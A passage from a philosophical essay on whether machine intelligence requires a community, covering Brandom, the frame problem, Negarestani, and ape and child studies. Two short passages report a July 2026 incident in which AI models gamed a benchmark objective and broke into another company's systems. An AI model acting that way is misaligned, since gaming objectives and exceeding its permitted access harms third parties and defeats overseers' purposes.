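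Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes the commitment Haugeland describes a commitment to chess rather than to a game that differs after the three-hundredth move. But Haugeland's account explains how a whole community can be wrong, which an appeal to agreement cannot.

Brian Cantwell Smith builds on Haugeland in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", which includes all calculation, however powerful, and what neural networks do. He contrasts it with "judgment", a form of deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. The hospital's system reckons when it works out a dose from a scan. A doctor exercises judgment when she sees that the dose makes no sense for the frail woman in front of her and suspects somebody has mixed up the scans. According to Smith, a machine capable of judgment would have to be concerned with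 the world and not only with its own representations. It would have to distinguish how things seem from how they are, give up its categories when they fail, and care about getting things right. He thinks people acquire judgment through a long upbringing in a culture, but he doesn't claim only humans could have it.

When Smith wrote, the best-known learning systems classified images or played board games, and he saw no sign that machines of this type could distinguish their representations from what they represented. Later systems have cast doubt on this premise. In ARC Prize's games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra worked out what the controls did by trying them, and invented its own notation for the objects. Language models that write programs can also run them, detect failures and rewrite the code. These systems make at least a working distinction between what seemed right and what was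 right. They also weaken the related premise that such machines depend on people to supply their categories.

Smith's premise that machines don't care about the world has held up better. The security incident of July 2026, in which models pursued a benchmark objective at the expense of what people wanted the benchmark to measure, is weak evidence for it. Students who cheat in exams pursue marks in the same way, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of judgment. No test score could show that a machine cares, so new results can't refute the premise, but this also makes it hard to assess. Smith needs to say what would be missing from a machine that checked, doubted and revised its conclusions as a careful doctor does.

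### Two machines

The table gives the implications of each account for two hypothetical machines. One explores a distant planet and has never exchanged a message with anyone. The other has no body and needs nothing, but it talks all day with people who correct it and argue with it.

| What standards or intelligence depend on | The solitary machine | The sociable machine without a body or needs |
|---|---|---|
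| Agreement with a community (Kripke's Wittgenstein) | Follows rules only in the sense that people may apply their own criteria to it | Follows rules if its answers agree with people's often enough |
| One other speaker (Davidson, Verheggen) | Has no thoughts | Could have thoughts if it and its partners can respond to the same things |
| Function (Millikan) | Can go wrong if design or selection gave its parts functions | Can go wrong on the same condition; company makes no difference |
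| Personal commitment (Haugeland) | Could get things right or wrong if it could commit itself to standards | Would have to commit itself; company is not enough |
| A body with needs (Dreyfus) | Could be intelligent if it had such a body and a situation to cope with | Nothing matters to it |
| Self-maintaining life (Hegel) | Could have an animal's intelligence if it were alive | Has no intelligence of its own |
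| Care for the world (Smith) | Could judge if it cared, but has had no upbringing to teach it | Only reckons until it comes to care |

Kripke's account is the easiest for a machine that interacts with people to satisfy. A language model that does sums much as people do meets his condition for meaning addition, and its lack of a body is irrelevant. Some critics claim both that intelligence is social and that chatbots lack it because they have no bodies. These claims rely on two different accounts, and each needs its own argument.

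Engineers might try to satisfy Dreyfus and Suther by building a robot that must find its own power and repair itself. Suther would object that its purpose still came from a designer. That seems right for the first such robot, but less clearly so for one whose ancestors had copied and altered themselves for a thousand generations, long after engineers stopped being involved.

A calculator's standard of correctness comes from its designer, but a designer's standard need not come from a community. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could make an abacus for his own use.

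### Minds that share no norms with us

Roden objects to deriving the limits of possible minds from the norms of human conversation. If every agent must be able to justify itself by shared norms, then whatever comes after human beings, however strange its body, will have to be social and will probably have a language. Roden thinks nobody can know this in advance.

Part of Roden's case is that Brandom can't explain how norms began. Brandom traces them to treating one another as committed or entitled, and creatures without language could do this only through their dispositions to react. In one of Brandom's examples, a ticket-taker lets people through a door. Roden points out that opening the door is consistent with a rule that admits ticket holders, but also with one that admits only ticket holders born within five miles. It is even consistent with a rule that admits nobody, if the ticket-taker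 broke it by mistake. This is Kripke's problem again, as Anandi Hattiangadi had already argued. A defender of Brandom may say that the rule in force is the one a suitable interpreter would find. But the defender then has to say who counts as an interpreter, and Roden thinks the only guide is our own habits of interpretation, which we barely understand.

A gap in Brandom's explanation doesn't show that there could be minds without shared norms, just as not knowing how the first cell arose doesn't show that there could be animals without cells. Roden claims only that we have no good reason to exclude such minds, which is reasonable given the gaps in Kripke's, Davidson's and Brandom's arguments.

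He also describes one such possible mind, a "hyperplastic" agent that could change its own structure as finely as it liked and remain an agent. It would have to predict the effects of tiny alterations to itself, and Roden argues that talk of beliefs and desires would not help it do this, and that creatures like us could not interpret it in those terms either. But people ordinarily recognise agents by working out what they want and believe, so it is hard to say what would make this an agent and not just a complicated process. Roden replies that it might still be open to some other kind of interpretation. The example is not detailed enough to prove that hyperplastic agents are possible, but it is a good reason not to treat the third step as true of all intelligence when the arguments for it concern human speech.

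### Which versions of the third step survive

The general claim that standards of correctness need a community is false. A whole community can be wrong about a sum, and Crusoe, alone on his island, can notice that he has misread his own diagram. Millikan's hoverflies are weaker evidence against the claim, because a defender can reply that a hoverfly never recognises its failures and so isn't answerable for them. That reply doesn't work against Crusoe, who can recognise his own mistake.

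Verheggen's version, which requires one other speaker, could still be right. To establish it, she would have to show that Crusoe can't be aware of his mistakes, not just that people usually become aware of theirs by talking to one another.

The narrower claim that some standards exist only because people hold one another to them is clearly true. Nobody can break a promise if there is no one to make promises to. What "green" means in English depends on English speakers, so a woman who uses the word for red things is misusing English even if she is following a rule of her own. Being answerable to other people also requires other people, almost by definition. But this helps the main argument only if having concepts consists in being answerable to others, and not just to the facts or to one's own rules. The argument would then depend almost entirely on its second step.

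The most promising version is the one Suther reserves for human reason. On this version, animals, and perhaps solitary people, are subject to standards, and a community is necessary only for norms that thinkers can question and revise. This fits human general intelligence better than a claim about all correctness does. But Crusoe can redraw his diagrams when they fail, so a defender still has to explain why Crusoe, alone on his island, couldn't also ask whether his way of solving the cube was a good one.

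## Whether the practice of giving reasons can be programmed

Even if the constitution claim is true, and a generally intelligent system has to take part in a practice of giving reasons, engineers might be able to write a program that takes part. The system would then be intelligent because of its place in the practice, which it would have because of its program, so the two views would conflict much less. Brandom examines this possibility in the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). Reza Negarestani, a philosopher and former systems engineer, makes it the subject of *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018).

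### Talking and long division

Brandom accepts Turing's conversational test as a criterion of sapience, as long as the conversation is unrestricted. He takes sapience to be the ability to talk, which requires making claims and dealing with reasons for and against them. A machine that could do everything speakers do in conversation would therefore be a speaker, whatever was inside it. Wolfendale objects that such tests confuse appearing to have a mind with having one. This objection carries less weight if sapience is an ability, because, as with swimming, anyone who can appear to do it in every situation can do it.

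The criterion is harder to reconcile with Brandom's account of commitment. On that account, Ann is committed to what she says partly because Ben may hold her to it, and people might hold one machine to what it says but not another that is equally fluent. Brandom could answer that anyone who argues with a machine in an unrestricted conversation is already holding it to what it says.

Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*, asked Brandom whether neural networks could have concepts. He said he saw no reason in principle why electronic computers could not be "discursive creatures". He doesn't think a thinker has to be able to feel, so he rejects John Searle's argument that artificial intelligence without sentience makes no sense. But he does distinguish sharply between sapient creatures and others. He thinks chimpanzees may follow norms, but sees no evidence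 that they track commitments and entitlements separately or pass entitlements on by testimony. He also holds that other uses of language depend on assertion. A builder's assistant who brings a slab whenever he hears "Slab!" has responded correctly to a sound, but ordering someone to shut a door requires a language in which one can say that the door is shut.

To program the practice of giving reasons, an engineer would have to produce a system that makes assertions. Brandom asks whether she could build that ability out of abilities that don't require language, and he uses long division as his model. To divide 96 by 4, a pupil finds the largest multiple of 4 that fits into 9, which is 8. She writes down 2, subtracts 8 from 9, brings down the 6 to make 16, and repeats the procedure to get 24. If she can already multiply and subtract, she only needs to learn a routine for when to do each. Brandom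 calls building a new ability from existing ones in this way algorithmic elaboration.

Pragmatic AI, as he calls it, is the claim that the ability to talk, like the ability to do long division, can be produced by a routine that combines simpler abilities. Something that cannot talk must be able to have each of these simpler abilities. Without this second condition, a theorist could count "knowing when a claim is justified" as one of them and explain nothing.

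### Fridgeons

Pragmatic AI faces an old difficulty in programming common sense. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como Metavocabulário Pragmático em Robert Brandom*, illustrate it with two colleagues, Alan and Beto, in a bar after work. One rule allows Alan to offer Beto a beer. Another forbids Alan to drink if he has to go back to work, and a third forbids the offer if Beto has had a problem with alcohol. But these rules may not apply if the work is easy, or if Beto says he is happy to have water while Alan drinks. Each possibility needs another rule, and a programmer never finishes adding them.

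A programmer could write a separate script for each type of situation, but the system would have to identify the type before choosing a script. For example, some friends go out for a birthday dinner and learn that the restaurant has run out of shrimp stew. If the stew was the birthday present, they should probably go somewhere else. If the present was paying the bill, they can stay. Both descriptions of the present fit the evening, and the right script depends on which one matters.

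This is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969 in a narrower, logical form. In its broad form, the problem is how a reasoner picks out what is relevant and ignores the rest, while still noticing when something it ignored begins to matter. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) reports that Fodor compared it to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking".

Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, gives the example of someone who strikes a dry, well-made match and infers that it will light. The inference fails if the match is in a strong electromagnetic field. It is good again if the match is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, but it fails even then if the room contains no oxygen. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because a new premise can spoil an inference that was good without it. A valid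 proof in arithmetic, by contrast, stays valid whatever else one learns.

Speakers can also invent new properties to consider. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any physical particle that exists while his fridge is on, so turning on the fridge makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon. A reasoner who had to check what each change implied would then have to ask whether a floor made of fridgeons could still hold her weight. Nobody worries about this, but for any such property, somebody can describe a case in which it would matter. If Fodor had bet his house that there would be no fridgeons at noon, he would have good reason to think about them.

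Brandom's argument against pragmatic AI then runs:

1. Anyone who makes claims has to treat some inferences as good and others as bad.
2. Whether an inference is good can depend on anything else the speaker believes, including beliefs about properties like being a fridgeon.
3. No speaker can check all of this, so she must be able to ignore nearly all of it.
4. Nobody can ignore what she could not attend to, and only a creature with a language can attend to many of these properties.
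5. So talking requires an ability that only talkers have, and no routine can build it entirely from the abilities of non-talkers.

Brandom admits that this is not a knock-down argument. He offers it as a reason for pessimism.

Schaefer replies that animals face a similar problem and cope with it. Pouncing on a young animal is usually a good way for a lioness to get food, but not when the young animal is an elephant with its parents nearby. Anything she perceives might affect whether a move is wise, just as any belief might affect an inference. Yet while she stalks a zebra, she ignores the fact that a pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra, and she doesn't consider spinning round three times. She could consider spinning, since she would if a circus gave her food for it. People similarly ignore fridgeons until they take a philosophy class. If an animal without language can ignore things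 it could attend to, then the skill isn't unique to language users.

The comparison is imperfect because a circus could teach a lioness to spin but not to think about Fodor's fridge, so Brandom can insist that speakers have vastly more to ignore. But it doesn't follow that ignoring it takes a special skill. A person who has never heard of fridgeons ignores them without effort, as the lioness does. Schaefer argues that we need to explain only why people attend to certain things, and he thinks the explanation lies in their surroundings, conditioning and interests rather than in principles they could defend. He accepts that this doesn't yet explain why the right consideration so often comes to mind.

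He also asks why ignoring has to be a basic ability, since it might be made up of simpler ones. Brandom answers in a footnote that we have no idea how to break it down. That was a fair description of what people knew in 2008, but it gives no reason to think it can't be done.

### Trained abilities

In the same chapter, Brandom describes a second way in which one ability can develop from others. Children who can control a pencil well enough for other tasks can learn to draw through suitable exercises, although no routine for combining pencil strokes amounts to being able to draw. Whether the training works depends on contingent facts about the learner's body and psychology, and even about the particular teacher and pupil. Brandom finds this idea throughout Wittgenstein's later work, including in the example of the pupil who learns to continue a series of numbers.

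So Brandom's argument counts against writing a program for talking, but it leaves open whether somebody could train a machine to talk. Perini-Santos and Barth point out that his idea of training closely resembles machine learning. Nobody writes rules for Alan and Beto. A network trained on enough examples may pick up patterns too faint and numerous for a programmer to list. Perini-Santos and Barth argue that the resulting skills aren't elaborations of the training procedure, because the same procedure produces different skills when the data are different.

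That seems right, but it concerns only how a network gets its skills. Once trained, a language model works by an arithmetic routine, as long division does. It turns words into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them using billions of stored numbers, applies a few simple functions, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. A clerk with enough paper and an enormous amount of time could carry out every step without knowing the language.

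Brandom wrote before such models existed, so the rest of this argument applies his definitions to a case he did not discuss. Perhaps language models don't talk. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's ideas to argue that current models only conform to regularities. Perini-Santos and Barth hold that models of the GPT type follow the statistics of language without regard to what the language is about. If they are right, these models are not a counterexample to step 5. But a critic who accepts Turing's criterion has to find the failure in what the models do. If a model did everything that speakers do, a critic who still said it was merely conforming to regularities would have abandoned the criterion.

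Alternatively, the models do talk, in which case talking can be built out of arithmetic and step 5 is false. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) explores Brandom's theory of meaning as a framework for understanding these systems. If the framework fits, this option becomes more attractive, but a theory of what a model's words mean wouldn't show that the model has claimed anything.

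Pragmatic AI requires that non-talkers could have the component abilities, and it doesn't matter who discovered how to combine them. An opponent might object that the stored numbers come from text that talkers wrote, but this doesn't disqualify the arithmetic. A pupil who does long division with a printed multiplication table is still following a routine, even though the person who made the table could multiply. The models' dependence on human writers supports something like the origin claim, but doesn't affect the constitution claim.

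Brandom's argument may concern only decompositions that a theorist could specify in advance and understand. His project was to find vocabularies in which people could say what they do when they use other vocabularies, and the billions of numbers in a trained network would be useless for that because nobody can read them. Perini-Santos and Barth stress that inspecting the numbers doesn't reveal which routines the network has learned. They also note that people most need to spell out their reasons when a situation changes character, as when Beto mentions his drinking, and nobody can write rules for those moments.

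This last option fits Brandom's text best, since he treated ignoring as basic because nobody knew how to break it down. It also fits what he told Frápolli and Wischin in 2018, that ignoring potentially relevant considerations was the biggest technical challenge for AI and that it remained to be seen whether neural networks were suited to it. On this reading, his argument limits what philosophers can explain by describing an algorithm, but not what engineers can build.

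### How language models treat irrelevant information

Perini-Santos and Barth deny that neural networks have solved the frame problem. They cite research from 2019 in which image classifiers relied more on the texture of an elephant's skin than on the animal's shape. Such a system may recognise an elephant in good light but miss it when only the outline is visible. It has learned which features are relevant in most of its training pictures but can't detect when other features become relevant. Designers can make the system give more weight to shape, but that fixes only this kind of mistake. The example is good, but their further claim that existing models usually keep to specific domains hardly describes the models of 2026.

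Language models handle relevance in a way that Brandom's argument did not anticipate. In the standard design, the network gives each earlier word in the text a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If three words have scores of 4, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the second and third contribute almost nothing to that step. The network repeats this many times with different scores. It ignores a word by giving it a tiny weight, so it must process the word first. Fodor and Brandom pictured a reasoner going through possible implications one by one and never finishing. A network that weighs everything in its input at once, with a fixed amount of computation, doesn't have that problem, so step 3 seems to need more support. But the formula doesn't explain what makes the scores right. They come from training and can be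 wrong.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested language models on school arithmetic problems with an added remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. Such remarks reduced the tested models' accuracy by up to 65%.

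Those models are now two years old, and people make the same mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children used the two numbers to produce an answer. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and a model trained on such problems could easily learn the same. Mistakes like these are failures to ignore irrelevant information, and we wouldn't conclude from them that the children can't talk.

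More recent evidence comes from ARC Prize's games without instructions, where GPT-6 Astra scored much lower when it had to rely on notes it had chosen to carry forward. Perhaps it recognises what matters now better than it predicts what will matter later. The scores can't establish this, because the harness that made it rely on notes also discarded its private reasoning. The games are also small, closed worlds that contain nothing like a fridgeon.

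### Joining a practice or starting one

Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that people should separate two questions about machines. The first is whether a computer could join our practice and use words we have already given meanings to. The second is whether a group of computers could give meanings to the messages they exchange without our help. He considers the second much more challenging but sees no reason in principle why computers couldn't do either. He says computers are already "second-class members" of our community because we rely on them as reporters, for instance when they detect things we cannot.

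He adds that the members of a machine community could be separate programs inside one physical machine. This matters for the constitution claim because a computer whose programs made claims, challenged one another and kept score would look like a solitary system from the outside, yet it would contain a practice of giving reasons. Whether such a system counts as an individual or a community depends on how one draws its boundary.

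A community could also make the frame problem easier for each of its members. According to Brandom, a reasoner doesn't have to worry about a consideration that might undermine her inference until somebody brings it up. Alan can offer the beer and leave it to Beto to say that he no longer drinks. Participants who know different things then share the work of noticing what is relevant. Somebody still has to notice, so this doesn't explain how relevance works. But it gives reasoners a computational reason to need one another, which a defender of the computational view could welcome.

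### Negarestani's community of automata

Negarestani takes up Brandom's harder question in *Intelligence and Spirit*. At the book's launch in New York in November 2018, its editor, Robin Mackay, explained that two ideas from Hegel guide it. The first is that Geist, Hegel's word for mind or spirit, is defined by what it does. The second is that Geist never belongs to an individual alone, but implies a community and in particular a shared language. The first idea is functionalism and the second is close to the constitution claim, so Negarestani rejects the choice between the two views from the start.

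In the published conversation, Negarestani and Mackay set out a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest consists of intelligent behaviours, such as recognising patterns or finding a way through a maze, which are common in nature and which algorithms can reproduce. The second is mind, which gives the world and its own thoughts a structure that makes them intelligible. The highest is intelligence, which works out what to think and do with the mind's abilities and can revise those abilities. Negarestani uses "intelligence" more narrowly than most researchers do, since a system could solve every problem people set it and still be on the lowest level. He doubts that piling up learning algorithms would ever produce objective standards or ways of revising them, and says that what matters is how the processes fit together.

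Negarestani uses a thought experiment, which Mackay calls a toy model, to find out how they might fit together. He starts with a simple automaton that has sensors and asks what else it would need before we recognised it as intelligent. The automaton can't reach that point alone, so he places it in a community of automata and describes what they would need to share a language. He takes parts from computer science, logic and research on artificial speech, and expects later researchers to replace them with better ones. His artificial general intelligence also has to pass through the stages of an infant and a child, an idea he credits to Turing, and then forms a conception of a wider world than the one it first perceived.

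This process depends mostly on language. The book's seventh chapter, *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, is about how a system that only manipulates expressions could come to mean anything by them. Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that it couldn't. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside take his replies for those of a fluent speaker, but he understands none of it. Negarestani agrees that more rules alone won't help, but he thinks Searle has made meaning more mysterious than it is. Following Brandom, he holds that an expression gets its meaning from its justified use in a social practice. On this view, rules for manipulating symbols are enough for meaning if they are coupled with the right kind of interaction.

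The chapter's subtitle is "Language as Interaction as Computation". A program for long division receives its input, runs and stops, whereas in interactive computation new input arrives while the process is running and may depend on what the process has already done. A conversation works in this interactive way, and some logicians treat logic as a conversation. Negarestani draws on Jean-Yves Girard's ludics, an abstract theory of this kind. Paul Lorenzen's dialogical logic, from the late 1950s, is easier to follow. It explains each logical word by how a claim containing it can be challenged.

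| Claim | What a challenger can do | How the speaker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Pick either part | Defend that part |
| A or B | Ask for one of the parts | Choose a part and defend it |
| If A, then B | Grant A | Defend B, or challenge A |
| Not A | Assert A | Challenge A |

If logic is treated as a game between a speaker and a challenger, a claim is logically true when the speaker can win however the challenger plays. For example, to challenge "If it is raining, it is raining", the challenger has to grant that it is raining, and the speaker then only has to repeat it. Giving and answering challenges is, in this framework, a computation that two parties carry out between them. The rules explain words like "and" and "if" very well, but not "red", because they don't specify how to defend the claim that a cloth is red. They also don't specify which of countless objections are worth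 raising, so the frame problem arises again.

### Objections to Negarestani

Vincent Le criticised the book in *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), setting Negarestani against Nick Land, a philosopher who expects capitalism and technology to produce an intelligence independent of human reason. From Land's standpoint, Negarestani treats the human way of being intelligent, with its conversations and shared norms, as a requirement for all intelligence. Roden's hyperplastic agents raise a similar worry, since they might share no norms with us.

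Negarestani would deny that he treats people as the standard. At the launch he complained about tests that do, and asked why an artificial general intelligence would want to make coffee that tastes good to human beings. He thinks existing human experience is a starting point that both people and machines should try to get beyond. This answers part of the criticism, since he allows a mind's senses, concepts and purposes to change beyond recognition. But in his account a community with a shared language is part of what Geist is, so he doesn't treat it as a human peculiarity that a mind could outgrow. A defender can fall back on Mackay's description of the toy model as an inquiry into what an automaton would need for *us* to recognise it as intelligent. The answer to that more modest question doesn't exclude an intelligence that we would fail to recognise.

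Searle can also reply that the man in the Chinese room already interacts, because people pass him messages and he passes messages back. If the room lacks the ability to defend or withdraw a claim, a better rule book could add it, and the man would still understand no Chinese. Negarestani has to answer, as other functionalists do, that the speaker is the whole system and not the man. His appeal to interaction helps explain what the system does that counts as understanding, but it won't persuade anyone who is sure that understanding must be in the man's head.

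A single computer can run two programs that talk to each other by switching between them, and a large enough program can do everything the pair does. This makes it unclear what interaction adds. If the pair's conversation gives their words meaning, running one program can be enough for meaning. Negarestani can then keep his claim that no amount of basic symbol manipulation can generate meaning only if he limits it to each automaton on its own, or to programs without the right organisation. Defenders of the computational view can welcome this result, because the community still matters, but as a way of organising a computation.

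The toy model shows less than the finished machine would. Whenever the automaton lacks something, Negarestani can supply a part that has the required function, and no experiment tests whether the parts would work together. Mackay calls the result a "tentative patchwork of specifications". Specifications are useful even if nobody has built the machine they describe, and a builder following these would work on interaction between agents as well as on the power of each. But they can't show that a machine built differently would fail.

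### Wolfendale on wisdom, creativity and autonomy

Wolfendale also draws on Kant and Hegel, but he begins with the individual thinker. In his Aeon essay, he divides what is special about people into three capacities and considers how far machines could have each.

Wisdom is the capacity to use one's intelligence. People break a problem into parts and apply a suitable skill to each. They also treat understanding a problem as a problem in its own right, and when they are stuck they may change their idea of what is possible or what is at stake. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could beat the best human chess players, but it would never consider tipping over the board or bribing a judge. Wolfendale calls language the medium of this thinking about thinking, and he believes this is why language models improved so much once they began to write out intermediate steps.

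When the models in the July 2026 security incident broke into another company's systems, they did something closer to tipping over the board. That required a change in the idea of what is possible, which AlphaZero could not have made. Wolfendale's example therefore no longer separates people from machines as neatly as it did. But the models were still pursuing the benchmark objective that people had given them, and they found a new way to reach it without evaluating whether it was worth reaching.

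Creativity is the capacity to invent rules. Recognising a great novel is easier than writing one, and checking a proof is easier than finding it. When nobody can search through all the possibilities, people rely on shortcuts that work well enough, and each person's habits and biases begin to form a style. Wolfendale claims that no amount of computing power could make producing a solution as easy as judging one. Most computer scientists believe something similar about a large class of mathematical problems, but nobody has proved it. Even if Wolfendale's claim is true, it applies equally to people and machines, so it gives no reason to expect machines to be less creative.

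Autonomy is the capacity to question one's own motives. An agent whose motives all served a single fixed aim, such as survival or pleasure, would not be choosing for itself, because the aim would have come from nature or upbringing. According to Wolfendale, people have many projects, preferences and principles, and they revise them when they conflict. An idea of who they want to be holds these together, and that idea can change too. He thinks machines are already beginning to be creative and may soon be wise, but that neither creativity nor wisdom would make them autonomous.

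Wolfendale disagrees with Dreyfus and Haugeland about whether free thought or free action comes first. They argued that changes to the rules of thought cannot themselves follow rules, since this would lead to an infinite regress. They therefore traced free thought back to the free action of a living being or a person. Wolfendale replies that they never explain the mechanism behind such choices. He treats free action as a result of free thought, so a machine could begin without a body or biological needs, first learning to rethink its problems and later applying the same ability to its motives.

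Wisdom and creativity, as Wolfendale defines them, seem open to a solitary thinker that has somehow acquired a language. Other people enter his account mainly when he turns to autonomy, where he draws on Kant and Hegel's ideas about answering to others. Computation could then give a system most of what researchers mean by general intelligence, while being a person would require participation in a practice. This division is attractive, but for it to hold, Wolfendale must explain why questioning one's goals requires accountability to others when questioning one's understanding of a problem does not. A scientist who reframes a problem also has to be able to defend the new framing, and Wolfendale gives no reason to treat her case differently.

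## How far human intelligence depends on other people

Philosophers can stipulate that Robinson Crusoe, alone since birth, learns to solve a Rubik's cube and corrects his own diagrams. Raising a real child alone to see whether this is possible would be unethical, so researchers have tested the origin claim indirectly, for example by comparing children with apes or by studying deaf people who grew up without a language they could learn. Some of this work also bears on whether human groups have an intelligence of their own.

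### Children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that young children have special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that these skills make most other human abilities possible. A rival explanation is that people differ from other apes simply in being better at thinking. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from starting school.

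| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing out a baited cup | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The overall scores fit the hypothesis well. But the children also beat the chimpanzees at three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

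In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same battery to 13 macaques and five baboons, which scored much like the apes. Chimpanzees did better than macaques at spatial tasks and tool use, but not at any of the social tasks. If the battery barely distinguishes chimpanzees from macaques, it may also miss differences between chimpanzees and children, which makes their tie on the physical tasks less impressive.

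Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) make a more serious criticism in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old, and most had never had the daily practice with pointing and give and take that children get at home. In an earlier study, two apes raised among people did about as well as children at using a pointing gesture to find something hidden. Herrmann and colleagues could reply that their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and that discomfort with the tests would have lowered their scores on the physical tasks too. But this doesn't address the apes' lack of practice with pointing, which matters mainly in the social tasks. The criticism weakens the claim that evolution alone explains the gap, but it supports the origin claim, because it implies that even an ape's social skills depend on its upbringing.

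Herrmann and colleagues hypothesize that a child who grew up without a culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Their study did not test this directly, since every child in it had grown up in a culture.

### From joint attention to norms

Michael Tomasello, who worked on that study, attributes the human difference to shared intentionality, the ability to act with another person as a "we". *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* summarises the two steps in his account. At about nine months, infants begin to attend to things jointly with an adult, for instance by pointing at them or holding them up. At about three years, they begin to think of themselves as members of a group with its own conventions and norms.

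Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) describe the experiments behind the second step. A child learns a game in which players move a token to a certain place in a certain way. A puppet says it is joining in, then moves the token to the right place in the wrong way. Children often protest or show the puppet what to do, but they don't object when the puppet does the same thing in a context where it isn't a mistake. Because the puppet's mistake does the child no harm, *The emergence of human prosociality* treats such protests as better evidence of commitment to a norm than obedience, which may only be a way to avoid punishment. In *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, Tomasello (2025) says that children start to use words such as "should" and "must" between the ages of three and five, and that by five they can invent rules for a game and regard them as binding on everyone concerned.

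These children distinguish what is incorrect from what is merely unusual, as participants in Brandom's practice must. But the children in the ape study were two and a half, and they already scored twice as high as the apes on social tasks. So either that advantage doesn't depend on understanding norms, or the understanding begins before age three. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, found that toddlers who had learned a simple game-like action corrected people who did it differently. It is hard to say which explanation is right, because a toddler could do this by expecting things to be done the way "we" do them, without any idea of a rule that applies to everybody.

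It is also unclear how much of this is uniquely human. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* denies that apes have group-wide norms, since an ape that breaks up a fight mostly benefits from the peace. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that other researchers find important elements of shared intentionality in great apes and even in dogs.

### Knowledge that builds up

Culture is cumulative when people keep earlier improvements and add to them. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) studied this by giving children and animals a puzzle box. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The children won stickers, and the animals won carrot, apple and grapes.

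Fifteen of 35 children aged three and four reached the last stage of a puzzle box while working in small groups for two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, although each group had 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey did in 53 hours. The children told one another what to do ("push that button there") and gave away 215 of their stickers, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food. Every child who reached the last stage had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly copied others, and none of the 11 children without such help reached it. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity explain why human culture accumulates. Victoria Horner, a chimpanzee researcher quoted in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, wondered whether the children would have been as easy-going if they had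 been playing for sweets instead of stickers.

The experiment did not test children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) did this in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, giving the same box to 35 children individually for up to 20 minutes. Nine of them reached the last stage, not significantly fewer than the 15 in the original study. Working in a group seems to have helped mostly at the beginning. In groups, 27 children solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 alone, but in each study 56% of the children who solved the first stage went on to finish.

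Reindl and colleagues trace part of the dispute to two definitions. Some researchers call culture cumulative whenever a skill improves as it passes from one learner to the next. Others also require the result to be beyond what one individual could invent, and the puzzle box doesn't meet that requirement. The origin claim depends on the second definition, because a skill that a child can work out alone doesn't show that she needs other people. Young children may not be able to produce culture of that kind. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, had children build towers in a chain, with each child learning from earlier ones, and the improvements did not accumulate.

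Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives examples of people relying on traditions whose purpose they may not understand. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide. Women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but chronic poisoning could still develop over several years. A woman who dropped the apparently pointless steps would save hours of work every day and probably never connect her later illness with the change. Experimenting on her own would leave her worse off than trusting the tradition. Henrich also describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861 and tried to live on a fern called nardoo. Local people knew how to prepare it safely. The explorers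 skipped some of the steps and died, probably in part because the plant had destroyed their vitamin B1.

These cases are convincing evidence that people depend on others for knowledge, but Burke and Wills were educated adults who lacked a recipe. If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet proposes, they were as intelligent in the desert as at home. If it is success across many environments, as Legg and Hutter propose, they were less intelligent than the people who lived there, and most of the difference came from knowledge those people had inherited.

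### Islands and toolkits

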